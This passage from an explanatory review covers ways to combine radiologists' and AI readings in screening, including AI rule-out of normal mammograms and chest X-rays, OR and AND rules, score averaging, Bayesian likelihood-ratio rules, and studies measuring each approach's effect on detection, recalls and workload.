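Dahlblom and colleagues focused on a cutoff of 3, which halves the number of readings. One of the seven dismissed cancers had shown up only on the ordinary mammogram, so double-read tomosynthesis lost six of its 127 cancers. The detection rate fell from 8.60 to 8.19 per 1,000 (p = 0.031), and the recall rate fell from 3.60% to 2.81%. The rule avoided about 18 false-positive recalls and 2,400 readings for every cancer lost.

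Whether automatic rule-out is worthwhile depends on how the programme uses the time it saves. Having two radiologists read tomosynthesis for everyone would have detected six more cancers than tomosynthesis with AI rule-out, but Malmö would have needed about twice the reading time. Tomosynthesis with AI rule-out would have taken roughly as long as double reading of ordinary mammograms and detected 121 cancers instead of 95.

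In both studies, the AI mostly dismissed mammograms that radiologists also found easy. Yala and colleagues' AI dismissed 19% of examinations but only about 11% of the false-positive recalls, and the AI in Malmö dismissed 49% of examinations but only 27% of those recalls. The independence formula roughly multiplies a radiologist's false alarms by the share of examinations left, so it would overstate how many false alarms the AI removes.

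Sossavi and colleagues' pooled results for triage look better than those of the two simulations just described. Pooled detection was 1.02 times that of conventional reading, with 11% fewer recalls, while the simulations had detection ratios of 0.99 and 0.95. Pure rule-out cannot produce a ratio above 1 from recorded readings, because it only removes positive calls. But the pool also includes workflows that recall some women automatically, and the MASAI trial, in which the AI dismissed nobody.

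Eisemann and colleagues made a similar calculation from their German study, PRAIM, in which the AI tagged 56.7% of examinations as normal. If nobody had read these, the detection rate would have been 16.7% higher than in the comparison group without AI, and the recall rate 15.0% lower. With radiologists reading every examination, the detection rate was 17.6% higher. The difference implies that under 1% of the cancers detected with AI were in examinations tagged as normal.

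The true loss may be larger, because the radiologists could see the AI's tags. They spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. They may have missed cancers that a radiologist without the tag would have seen, and the calculation cannot include those losses.

The reading times also mean that dismissing 57% of the examinations would save only about 43% of the reading time. Reading is only part of a radiologist's job. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI*, a Norwegian study, estimated that halving the number of screen readings would have a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, since each reading takes only 30 to 60 seconds.

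### GEMINI keeps a human on every case

In the Scottish GEMINI study, published in March 2026, de Vries and colleagues simulated a workflow called "triage negatives" in which, despite the name, the AI never dismisses a case alone. A radiologist reads every mammogram. If neither the radiologist nor the AI flags it for recall, the result is normal and no second radiologist reads it. If either flags it, a second radiologist reads it and the usual process continues.

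A positive call from either reader keeps the case open, so the first stage is an OR rule. The AI can, however, remove the second radiologist's chance to overturn a normal result. Because one radiologist still reads every mammogram, the workflow can remove at most half of the initial readings.

At a high-sensitivity threshold, triage negatives reduced human readings by 37% and recalls by 12.2%, and kept all 106 cancers that routine double reading had detected. The avoided recalls involved about 60 women who had been recalled because of the second radiologist's reading, after neither the first radiologist nor the AI had flagged them. None had a detected cancer. With only 106 cancers, the result is still compatible with a true loss of up to about 3% of detected cancers.

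A variant let the AI replace the second radiologist whenever it agreed with the first, including on recalls. It saved 44% of readings and missed one cancer. De Vries and colleagues' primary workflow combined triage negatives with their extra review of cases that only the AI flagged. It raised detection by 10.4% and left recalls almost unchanged. It saved 31% of readings if one radiologist reviewed each extra case, but only 19% if three did.

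The simulated savings apply only to mammograms that the AI accepts. It rejected about one in ten because they fell outside its intended use.

### Normal chest X-rays

Autonomous reporting has gone further in chest X-rays, partly because hospitals take so many of them. Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial AI for 12 months at five British hospital sites without letting it affect patient care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays (20%) as normal.

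The AI had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 35% against the radiologists' reports, which implies that about 47% of the X-rays were abnormal. The formula gives 0.53 × 0.35 + 0.47 × 0.03 = 20%, which matches the observed figure. The saving is smaller than in mammography because fewer of the images are normal and the AI, at the threshold used, identifies only about a third of the normal ones.

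Expert reviewers examined the cases on which the AI and the report disagreed. After setting aside 412 cases in which software had misclassified the radiologist's report, they found 31 clinically significant misses. Storey and colleagues give the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but it is 0.25% among the X-rays that the AI would have removed from the worklist. Because the reviewers concentrated on disagreements, the count would not include findings that both the AI and the original radiologist missed.

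Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 studies in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. Their counts show how much a miss rate depends on the denominator used.

| Population | X-rays that were abnormal | X-rays dismissed | Abnormal among those dismissed | Abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, general population | 0.3% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 33% |
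| United Arab Emirates, visa screening | 1.5% | 71.5% | 0.1% | 4% |
| South Korea, health screening | 11% | 43% | 0.7% | 3% |
| Singapore, hospital patients | 61% | 29% | 5% | 2% |
| Denmark, hospital patients | 72% | 9% | 8% | 1% |

The Indian AI missed a third of all abnormal X-rays, yet only one in 1,000 of its normal results was wrong, because almost everyone was healthy. The Danish AI missed only 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, but those 10 made up 8% of the few that it dismissed. (The review lists the Danish share dismissed as 28%, which is actually the share of normal X-rays.)

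Vasilev and colleagues conclude that automatic rule-out systems are ready for clinical use. One of the two best results in their review comes from their own study in Russia, which reported 290 misses and no false alarms in 575,549 X-rays. Only two of the 11 studies were prospective.

The AI looks better when compared with radiologists than when judged on its miss rate alone. In the Danish study, Oxipit's ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.1%, compared with 72.3% for the radiologists' reports, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*. Sending the dismissed X-rays to the same radiologists would therefore probably not have recovered all 10 misses. In a later study by the Danish radiologist Louis Plesner and colleagues, a commercial tool used outside its approved purpose made no more critical misses than radiologists did,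 according to *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*, from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Plesner told RSNA that prospective testing should come before widespread use.

### What happens when the easy cases disappear

The main objection to all these simulations, which Mastrianni and colleagues raised about their own, is that radiologists may change their threshold once the AI has removed the least suspicious cases. In the worked example, the share of women with cancer rises from 0.6% in the whole population to 1.4% in the radiologist's worklist. A radiologist who knows that cancer is more than twice as common in the worklist may recall women on weaker evidence.

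This would not necessarily make the rule worse. Suppose the radiologist in the example has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, and makes errors independently of the AI. The table compares a fixed threshold with two possible reactions to the new worklist.

| | Cancers detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reads everything | 480 | 4,970 |
| AI rule-out, same threshold | 456 | 1,988 |
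| AI rule-out, recalls more readily (85% and 8%) | 485 | 3,181 |
| AI rule-out, recalls less readily (75% and 3%) | 428 | 1,193 |

If radiologists recall more readily, the simulations overstate both the cancers lost and the recalls avoided, and the rule could detect more cancers than the radiologist alone. If they recall less readily, the rule loses about twice as many cancers as predicted.

A prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women tested the rule. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the AI dismissed low-risk examinations without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with the AI's support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. Compared with standard double reading, the cancer detection rate rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 and the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%.

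Dismissing cases cannot raise either rate, so the increases must come from how the radiologists read the remaining examinations, of which they recalled roughly 15%. A lower threshold for recall would explain this, but so would the AI's support, which may have pointed out tumours that the radiologists would have overlooked. The tomosynthesis results are evidence against a large general shift in threshold, since both rates stayed stable while the reading workload fell by 65.5%. However, a change in threshold and the AI's support could have cancelled each other out. To separate the two effects, radiologists would have to read the reduced worklist without seeing AI output.

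Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) warn in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that automatic rule-out could gradually affect how radiologists read the remaining X-rays. Radiologists stay confident in calling an X-ray normal by seeing many normal ones, so their thresholds may drift after months of mostly abnormal cases. A worklist of only difficult images may also tire them and cause more errors. Nash and colleagues report no measurements of either effect, but suggest mixing some randomly chosen AI-negative X-rays back into the worklist.

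### Approval and monitoring

Several regulators now allow autonomous reporting in some form. Oxipit received the first European CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays without abnormalities. But UK radiation regulations still require a human to sign off each report, so Nash and colleagues describe the practice as illegal there.

In September 2026, the German company Vara announced a CE mark for an autonomous AI that reads mammograms. VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026) explains that the AI may report clearly normal screening examinations without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads every other examination. Whether a programme may use it still depends on national guidelines. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, which Vara cites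 as evidence, tested an AI that supported radiologists and did not clear mammograms on its own. PRAIM supports autonomous use only through the retrospective calculation described above.

Once the AI is in use, its errors are hard to detect because no human reads the images it dismisses. Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI calls normal. In screening, such a sample would have to be very large. In the worked example, a 5% sample of the dismissed mammograms would require 2,984 readings and contain one or two cancers. To find ten of the AI's misses, radiologists would have to read about 25,000 of the 59,670 dismissed mammograms, which would cancel over 40% of the savings.

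Vara instead monitors each site's equipment, AI performance, recall rate and cancer detection rate, and returns a site to full human reading if these measures move outside set limits. This should catch a sudden fault, such as a new mammography machine that shifts all the scores. A gradual loss of sensitivity is harder to notice. If the AI's sensitivity in the example fell from 95% to 85%, a site that screens 20,000 women a year would detect about 82 cancers instead of 91, a difference within normal yearly variation.

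Gefter, a radiologist quoted in AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*, argues that autonomous AI needs reliable real-time detection of such drift and that methods for this do not exist. Vara's system is meant to provide one, but its announcement includes no data on how quickly the system detects missed cancers.

### Confirmation before a harmful action

The AND rule can also be useful when it saves no work. When a positive decision leads to something harmful or expensive, such as surgery, requiring two positive readings protects people who do not need it. Both readers can then judge every case, so the hospital still has a human reading of the cases that automatic rule-out would leave to the AI.

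Given the counts that Lehnen and colleagues reported for one radiologist and an AI, the AND rule is the best way to combine the two yes/no calls if a missed cancer is between about 2.3 and 43 times as bad as an unnecessary action. Compared with the OR rule, it would act on 262 women instead of 1,848 and find 30 fewer cancers.

That ratio falls as the action becomes more harmful, so the same readings may justify an OR rule for a second look at the images and an AND rule for an operation. The AND rule is a poor choice for emergencies such as a collapsed lung, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

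## Averaging scores from a human and an AI

The OR and AND rules reduce each reading to a yes or a no, so a radiologist who is almost certain of a tumour counts the same as one who only just decides to recall the woman. Averaging keeps the information about how confident each reader is, but it takes more preparation.

### From two scores to one decision

A hospital that wants to average readings has to take five steps:

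1. Collect a score from each reader before either sees the other's. Most AI products already produce one. The human has to give one too, such as a suspicion rating from 0 to 100.
2. Calibrate both scores to probabilities, using past cases with a known diagnosis. If 3% of the mammograms that a radiologist scored between 10 and 20 showed cancer, a score in that range becomes 3%.
3. Choose a weight for each reader.
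4. Calculate the weighted average.
5. Choose a cutoff above which the case counts as positive.

The past cases need the same prevalence of cancer as the patients the hospital will use the rule on, or the hospital has to correct for the difference. In a test set where half of the women have cancer, a calibrated reading of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. In a screening programme where 0.6% have cancer, the same image has odds of about 0.054 to 1, or a probability of about 5%.

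Even if both readings are calibrated, their average may not be. The cost-based cutoff from the earlier sections, C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN), applies only to calibrated probabilities, so the hospital must either calibrate the average itself or choose a cutoff by testing it on cases with known diagnoses.

### Three methods applied to one X-ray

Suppose 20% of patients who get a certain X-ray have a fracture. For one patient, the physician's calibrated probability is 2% and the AI's is 70%. A missed fracture is four times as bad as a false alarm, so the cutoff is 20%.

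Averaging the probabilities gives (2% + 70%) / 2 = 36%, and the case is positive.

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are 0 at 50%, and their size grows without limit as p approaches 0% or 100%. Here the log-odds are −3.89 for the physician and 0.85 for the AI. Their average is −1.52, which converts back to 18%, so the combined reading is negative.

Logistic regression estimates the weights from past cases instead of fixing them in advance. It fits the formula

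combined log-odds = a + b₁ × (physician's log-odds) + b₂ × (AI's log-odds).

If the past cases give a = 0.55, b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.8, the combined log-odds are −1.11, a probability of 25%, and the case is positive again.

The methods also respond differently when one reader is nearly certain:

| Method | Physician 2%, AI 70% | Physician 0.1%, AI 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 36% | 35% |
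| Average of log-odds | 18% | 5% |
| Logistic regression | 25% | 5% |

An average of probabilities barely changes when the physician goes from fairly sure to almost certain that there is no fracture. This matters in screening, where most probabilities are close to zero. With a cutoff of 2%, any single reading above 4% makes the average positive, whatever the other reading is. The rule then works much like an OR rule with a threshold of 4%. Averaging log-odds avoids this, but a reading of exactly 0% or 100% has infinite log-odds and determines the result regardless of the other reading. A hospital that averages log-odds therefore has to cap extreme scores.

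Neither kind of average adds up the evidence from the two readings. Suppose 1% of women have cancer, and the radiologist and the AI each give one woman a 10% probability of having it. Each reading raises her odds of cancer 11-fold. If their errors are independent, the two readings together raise her odds 121-fold, to a probability of 55%, but both kinds of average still give 10%.

If the two readers are independent, the correct formula adds their log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of the prevalence, so each reader has a weight of 1. An equal-weight average gives each a weight of one half, which is correct only if the second reading repeats the first. Between these extremes, if the readers are equally good and their scores follow normal distributions with correlation r, each should have a weight of 1 / (1 + r). The regression weights in the example add up to 1.4, as they would for two such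 readers with a correlation of about 0.43.

A sum and an equal-weight average of log-odds rank cases in the same order, so they lead to the same decisions if the hospital chooses each cutoff from data. The difference matters when someone reads the result as a probability or applies a cost-based cutoff to it.

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a regression for combining readers who each give an answer and a confidence rating. The method codes one answer as positive and the other as negative, multiplies by the confidence, and fits a weight for each reader. It works for any number of readers, but it needs confidence that rises with accuracy, because the ratings only add noise if people are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

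The regression ran in seconds and was more accurate than a Bayesian model that Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. Yáñez and colleagues suspect that the Bayesian model lost information by sorting continuous confidence scores into a few categories.

### When the human only says yes or no

Many screening programmes record only whether the radiologist would recall the woman. If this decision is coded as 1 or 0 and averaged with the AI's probability, using equal weights and a cutoff of 0.5, the result always follows the human. After a positive call, the average is (1 + p) / 2, which is above 0.5 for any AI probability p above 0. After a negative call, it is p / 2, which is below 0.5 for any p below 1, so an AI probability of 99% gives an average of 49.5%.

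The trap arises because 1 and 0 are the probabilities of a reader who is never wrong. Bayes' rule replaces them with the human's actual error rates. Suppose the radiologist has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. A positive call then occurs in 80% of women with cancer and 10% of women without it, so it multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.80 / 0.10 = 8. This number is the likelihood ratio of a positive call. A negative call occurs in 20% and 90% of the two groups, so its likelihood ratio is 0.20 / 0.90 = 0.22. The combined odds are

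combined odds = AI's odds × likelihood ratio of the human's call.

If the AI gives a probability of 30%, a positive human call raises it to 77% and a negative call lowers it to 9%.

The same formula gives a separate AI cutoff for each radiologist call. If false alarms and misses are equally bad, the combined odds must exceed 1 for a positive result. The AI's odds must then exceed 1/8 (a probability of 0.11) after a positive radiologist call, and 4.5 (a probability of 0.82) after a negative one. The radiologist's call therefore determines the result when the AI's probability is between 0.11 and 0.82, and the AI's reading determines it otherwise.

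Both cutoffs fall as a miss becomes worse relative to an unnecessary recall. In a screening programme where a miss is 50 times as bad, the cutoffs are 0.25% and 8.3%. If 0.6% of the women have cancer, the rule would overturn a radiologist's positive call only when the AI's estimate of the woman's risk is below 0.25%, which is less than half the average.

The simpler rules are also pairs of cutoffs. In the table, an AI working alone uses a threshold of 0.5.

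| Rule | AI cutoff after a human positive | AI cutoff after a human negative |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Human alone, or equal averaging of 0/1 with p | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 0 | 0.5 |
| AND | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bayes' rule (80% sensitivity, 90% specificity) | 0.11 | 0.82 |

The OR rule treats a positive human call as conclusive, so it moves the first cutoff to 0. The AND rule treats a negative human call as conclusive, so it moves the second cutoff to 1.

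A hospital can bring either rule closer to Bayes' rule by changing the AI's threshold. An OR rule with an AI threshold of 0.82 differs from Bayes' rule only when the radiologist calls a case positive and the AI's probability is below 0.11. An AND rule with a threshold of 0.11 differs only when the radiologist calls a case negative and the AI's probability is above 0.82. The AI's threshold therefore needs to be higher in an OR rule than when the AI is used alone, and lower in an AND rule.

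A weighted average can also reproduce the Bayesian cutoffs if the human's 0 or 1 has 41% of the weight and the overall cutoff is 0.479, so the trap comes from the equal weights. But the right weight and cutoff are hard to guess and change with the human's error rates, whereas Bayes' rule uses those rates directly.

The two-cutoff rule is still easy to state. A case is positive if the AI's probability is above 0.82, or if the human calls it positive and the AI's probability is above 0.11. In *Combining biomarkers to detect disease with application to prostate cancer*, Etzioni, Kooperberg and colleagues (2003) studied rules of this form for PSA, a blood protein that tends to rise with prostate cancer. One such rule calls a man positive if his PSA is above 10, or if it is above 3 and less than 20% of it is in the free form. Etzioni and colleagues note that clinicians prefer rules built from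 "and" and "or" because such rules are simple to interpret.

### Combining a human label with AI probabilities

Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, extended the Bayesian rule to more than two answers. Their method needs the person's confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each label to cases of each true class. Let φᵢⱼ be the share of class-j cases that the person labels i, and let mⱼ be the AI's calibrated probability for class j. If the person gives label i, the combined probability of class j is

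φᵢⱼ × mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ × mₖ.

The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, the matrix contains only the person's sensitivity, specificity and error rates, and the formula reduces to the two-cutoff rule.

In one example, a person labelled a distorted photograph of a bear as a dog. The AI gave "bear" a probability of 86%, which calibration reduced to 78%. Combining this with the human label lowered it to 74%, so the combined answer was still correct.

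Kerrigan and colleagues calibrated the AI by temperature scaling, which for two classes divides the log-odds by a constant called the temperature. A temperature of 1.5 turns a probability of 90% into 81%. They tested the method on photographs in ten categories, using one randomly chosen human label per image. These labels were wrong 4.62% of the time. The table gives the error rates for four AI models, with the combinations fitted on 5,000 labelled images.

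| AI model | AI alone | Human and AI labels | Human label and raw AI probabilities | Human label and calibrated AI probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 11.28% | 4.70% | 4.40% | 3.83% |
| ResNet-164 | 6.10% | 4.71% | 3.05% | 2.78% |
| PreResNet-164 | 5.00% | 4.36% | 2.90% | 2.43% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.25% | 3.39% | 2.22% | 2.01% |

Combining only the labels gave little or no improvement over the better reader. Most of the gain came from the AI's probabilities for individual images, which separate its confident answers from its uncertain ones.

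In another test, Kerrigan and colleagues changed only the AI's temperature, which didn't change its labels. When the AI was very underconfident, the combined error rate approached the human's, and when it was very overconfident, the rate approached the AI's. This is because an underconfident AI gives probabilities near 50%, which fall between the rule's two cutoffs, so the human decides. An overconfident AI gives probabilities near 0% or 100%, which fall outside the cutoffs and overrule the human.

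The method beat both the human and the AI after fitting on as few as ten labelled images. Ten images are too few to estimate the 100 entries of a confusion matrix, so most of the information came from the starting assumptions, which the images only adjusted. Kerrigan and colleagues assumed that the person was about as accurate as the AI had been on its training images, with errors spread evenly over the other categories, and that the AI was probably overconfident.

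Despite this result, ten cases are too few for a hospital to measure a radiologist's error rates. A radiologist who detects eight of ten cancers could have a true sensitivity between about 44% and 97%. Ten examples are more useful for calibrating the AI, because the temperature is a single number. For ResNet-110, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 5.2 to 3.0 percentage points with ten examples, and 5,000 examples did no better.

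Logistic regression can represent the same rule without fixing the weights in advance, but it has more parameters to estimate. It never did better than the confusion-matrix method on the first dataset, and it needed several hundred labelled images to do so on a second dataset of distorted photographs in 16 categories.

### Double counting

The confusion-matrix method assumes that the person's label and the AI's probabilities are independent once the true class is known. Kerrigan and colleagues checked this by measuring how much information each reader's label gave about the other's, given that class. The result, which would be 0 under independence, was 0.03 to 0.04 for the ordinary photographs and 0.12 to 0.36 for the distorted ones, rising with the strength of the distortion.

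Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, proved that the method fails when an AI has already extracted everything an image can reveal. A person looking at the same image then has nothing to add, but the formula still treats their label as new evidence. In the example above, a positive human call would raise the probability from 30% to 77%, although it should stay at 30%.

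When Nalisnick and colleagues varied the AI's temperature on the distorted photographs, the best-calibrated AI never produced the best combination. They also paired simulated human readers with an AI that diagnoses skin lesions from photographs. The best-calibrated AI produced the best combination when the simulated reader knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location. When the reader was a copy of the AI looking at the same image, the combination was most accurate with the worst-calibrated AI. These results are consistent with the earlier finding that calibration usually helps, because a calibrated AI can beat the raw one even if another temperature would improve the combination further.

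Radiology is closer to the second situation, since the radiologist and the AI usually read the same image. In the head CT study, the radiologist's sensitivity was 86% overall but only 59% for the bleeds that the AI missed. Using the overall figure for every scan therefore overstates the weight of a radiologist's positive reading when the AI's reading is negative, unless the radiologist's false-positive rate is similarly lower on those scans. A hospital could estimate the radiologist's sensitivity and specificity separately for low, middle and high AI scores. It would then not have to assume that they are the same at every score, but it would need many more cases.

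Double counting gets worse with more readers. *PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the formula that multiplies the likelihood ratios of several people. If two radiologists each have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, two positive calls multiply the odds by 64 and lower the AI cutoff to 1.5%. This is justified only if the radiologists err independently, but Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between the underlying scores of two people who classified the same images, compared with about 0.4 between a person and an AI.

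### How weak the second reader can be

If both readers give full scores, a simple model shows when an average improves on the better reader. The model assumes that each reader's scores follow one normal distribution among healthy cases and another, with the same spread, among diseased cases. The separation d is the distance between the two means in standard deviations. A separation of 2 corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, and a separation of 1.5 to 0.86.

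Put both readers' scores on a scale where the standard deviation is 1, and let r be the correlation between them among cases with the same true status. Jones (2016), in *A tutorial on cue combination and Signal Detection Theory*, explains the derivation for independent scores, and the correlation adds one term. The sum of the two scores has means that lie d₁ + d₂ apart. Its variance is 1 + 1 + 2r, so its standard deviation is √(2(1 + r)). An equal-weight average therefore has a separation of

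(d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + r)).

Averaging instead of adding halves both the distance and the standard deviation, so the separation is the same.

The best linear weights are proportional to d₁ − r × d₂ for the first reader and d₂ − r × d₁ for the second. They give a separation of

√((d₁² + d₂² − 2r × d₁ × d₂) / (1 − r²)).

Su and Liu (1993) showed in *Linear-Combinations of Multiple Diagnostic Markers* that for normally distributed scores such as these, the best linear combination has the highest sensitivity at every specificity, so the same weights are best at every cutoff.

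At a specificity of 90%, an AI with a separation of 2 has a sensitivity of 76.4% working alone, and a radiologist with a separation of 1.5 has a sensitivity of 58.6% working alone.

| Correlation | Separation, equal weights | Separation, best weights | Best weights (AI : human) | Sensitivity, equal weights | Sensitivity, best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.47 | 2.50 | 1.3 : 1 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
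| 0.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2 : 1 | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| 0.7 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 9.5 : 1 | 73.1% | 76.5% |

At a correlation of 0.4, much of the gain is lost. At 0.7, equal averaging does worse than the AI alone, and even the best weights add almost nothing. The choice of weights makes little difference when the correlation is low. Similarly, Jones found that quite different models of how people combine sight, hearing and other senses often predict nearly the same performance.

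The break-even point follows from the first formula. If the first reader is the better one, equal averaging helps only when (d₁ + d₂) / √(2(1 + r)) is larger than d₁. Dividing by d₁ and rearranging gives

d₂ / d₁ > √(2(1 + r)) − 1.

Equal averaging helps only if the weaker reader has at least 41% of the better reader's separation when their errors are independent, 73% when the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 84% when the correlation is 0.7. For example, if the AI has an area under the curve of 0.92, the human needs at least 0.72 with independent errors and 0.85 with a correlation of 0.5.

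Experiments with pairs of people support the threshold for independent readers. Pezzulo, Roche and Saint-Bauzel (2021), in *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, asked 17 pairs to decide which of two images contained an odd target. When partners disagreed, they settled the answer by moving linked handles that let each feel the other's force. An earlier model of confidence sharing predicted a joint sensitivity of (s₁ + s₂) / √2, which is the equal-weight formula at r = 0. Although the partners negotiated instead of following a fixed rule, pairs did better than their better member when the weaker one had more than about 40% of the stronger one's sensitivity, and worse below that, as the model predicted.

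Averaging calibrated log-odds gives some protection against a weaker reader, because the better reader's log-odds are more spread out and so count for more. If the readers' errors are independent and their scores are normally distributed, the resulting weights are optimal. But the method does not account for correlation between the errors. In the example with a correlation of 0.7, it gives a separation of 1.93, below the AI's 2.00.

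With the best weights, adding a second reader can never reduce accuracy in this model, because that reader can be given a weight of zero. The human's weight is zero when d₂ = r × d₁ and negative when d₂ is smaller. With a negative weight, a higher suspicion score from the radiologist lowers the combined score, which helps cancel errors that both readers share. Steyvers and colleagues point out that a higher correlation lowers a pair's accuracy only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker reader's separation to the stronger reader's. A hospital would need a very precise and stable estimate of the correlation before relying on a negative weight.

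Real scores may not be normally distributed either. Liu, Liu and Halabi warn in *A min–max combination of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* that weights derived from normal distributions can perform much worse when the scores follow other distributions. They propose a weighted combination of each case's highest and lowest scores. For two readers on a common scale, this includes all three basic rules: a cutoff on the higher score alone is the OR rule, a cutoff on the lower score alone is the AND rule, and equal weights give the ordinary average.

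### Why the likelihood ratio gives the best ranking

The likelihood ratio of a pair of scores is how often that pair occurs among diseased cases divided by how often it occurs among healthy ones. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, calling a case positive when this ratio exceeds a cutoff gives the highest possible sensitivity at a given false-positive rate. *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* gives the formal version.

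Suppose a hospital can tolerate false alarms on 10% of healthy patients. Each pair of scores it calls positive detects some share of the diseased patients and falsely flags some share of the healthy ones. The likelihood ratio is the first share divided by the second, so the hospital should start with the pairs that have the highest ratio and stop when false alarms reach 10%. Any other selection accepts some pairs with a lower ratio while rejecting some with a higher one, and exchanging them would detect more disease for the same number of false alarms.

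If the readers give only yes/no calls, the usual rules already follow this order. In the chest X-ray study, lowering the cutoff gave the AND rule first, then the AI alone, then the OR rule.

With full scores, OR and AND usually fall short. Take the AI and the radiologist from the example above, with independent errors. At 90% specificity, an OR rule with the best possible pair of thresholds calls a case positive if the AI's score is more than about 1.48 standard deviations above the healthy average or the radiologist's is more than 1.85 above it. Now compare two cases:

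| AI's score | Radiologist's score | Likelihood ratio | OR rule | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 11 | Negative | Positive |
| 1.5 | −1.0 | 0.2 | Positive | Negative |

The OR rule rejects the case that both readers score as quite suspicious and accepts the one that the AI scores only slightly higher and the radiologist considers healthy. An AND rule makes the opposite mistake, rejecting a case with an extremely high AI score because the radiologist's score is just below the threshold. Over all cases at 90% specificity, the best OR rule has a sensitivity of 80.9% and the best AND rule 81.8%, compared with 88.4% for an equal-weight average and 88.8% for the best-weighted average.

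The hospital can rank cases by the probability of disease given both scores instead of calculating likelihood ratios directly. Broemeling shows that this probability always rises with the likelihood ratio, so the two rank cases identically and have the same ROC curve. Logistic regression can estimate the probability from past cases. However, the guarantee applies to the true probability. A regression fitted to few diseased cases or to the wrong population may rank patients worse than a simple average or even an OR rule.

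## Averaging tested in medicine, face matching and other tasks

According to the model in the previous section, an equal-weight average beats the better reader only if the weaker one is not too far behind and the two make different errors. Experiments with radiologists, forensic examiners, physicians and investors have tested this. In each, people and AI systems judged the same cases separately, and researchers merged the judgments afterwards, so the merged result never affected a patient or a suspect. The older AI systems were often weaker than the experts. Several newer ones are far better than the experts, and adding a human's judgment to theirs helps much less.

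### When the human was the better reader

The largest test grew out of a public competition in 2016 and 2017, in which 126 teams wrote software to detect breast cancer on mammograms. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* describes how the organisers combined the scores of eight leading programs with the radiologist's decision, coded as 1 for a recall and 0 otherwise. They used logistic regression to fit the weights on about 101,000 American examinations. They then applied the formula once to 43,257 other examinations from the same American health system and once to 166,578 from Stockholm, and compared specificities at the human readers' sensitivity.

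| Human input | Sensitivity | Specificity, human alone | Specificity, human and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American radiologist | 85.9% | 90.5% | 92.0% |
| First Swedish radiologist | 77.1% | 96.7% | 98.5% |
| Swedish consensus of two radiologists | 83.9% | 98.5% | 98.1% |

When matched to the sensitivity of single radiologists, the eight programs together had a specificity of only 76.1% on the American examinations and 92.5% on the Swedish ones. Although the programs were weaker on their own, adding their scores to one radiologist's call removed about a sixth of the false alarms in the United States and more than half, roughly 3,000, in Sweden.

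A regression with a yes/no input works like the two-cutoff rule from the previous section, so it can cancel recalls with very low AI scores and make up for any cancers lost that way with cancers that only the AI scored as highly suspicious. The organisers read the specificity off the ROC curve of the test data, but a hospital has to fix its cutoff beforehand and may land on a different point of the curve.

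In the third row, the formula did slightly worse than the human readers. The investigators attribute this to the weights, which the regression had learned from single American radiologists. By the rates in the table, a recall by an American radiologist multiplied the odds of cancer by about 9, while a recall by the Swedish consensus multiplied them by about 56. The formula therefore gave the consensus too little weight relative to the AI. Weights learned from consensus calls should have done at least as well as the consensus alone, because the regression could have reduced the AI's weight to almost zero.

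*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested averaging with four face-matching algorithms of increasing strength. The study gave 57 professional facial examiners 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and 8 showing different people. The examiners had three months and could use their own tools. They rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person). The algorithms scored the same pairs. The investigators rescaled those scores to the human range and took a plain average with each examiner's rating. The median examiner had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93.

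| Algorithm | Area under the curve, alone | One examiner averaged with it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.68 | No better than one examiner |
| 2016 | 0.76 | As good as two examiners |
| 2017, first version | 0.85 | As good as two examiners |
| 2017, second version | 0.96 | Better than two examiners |

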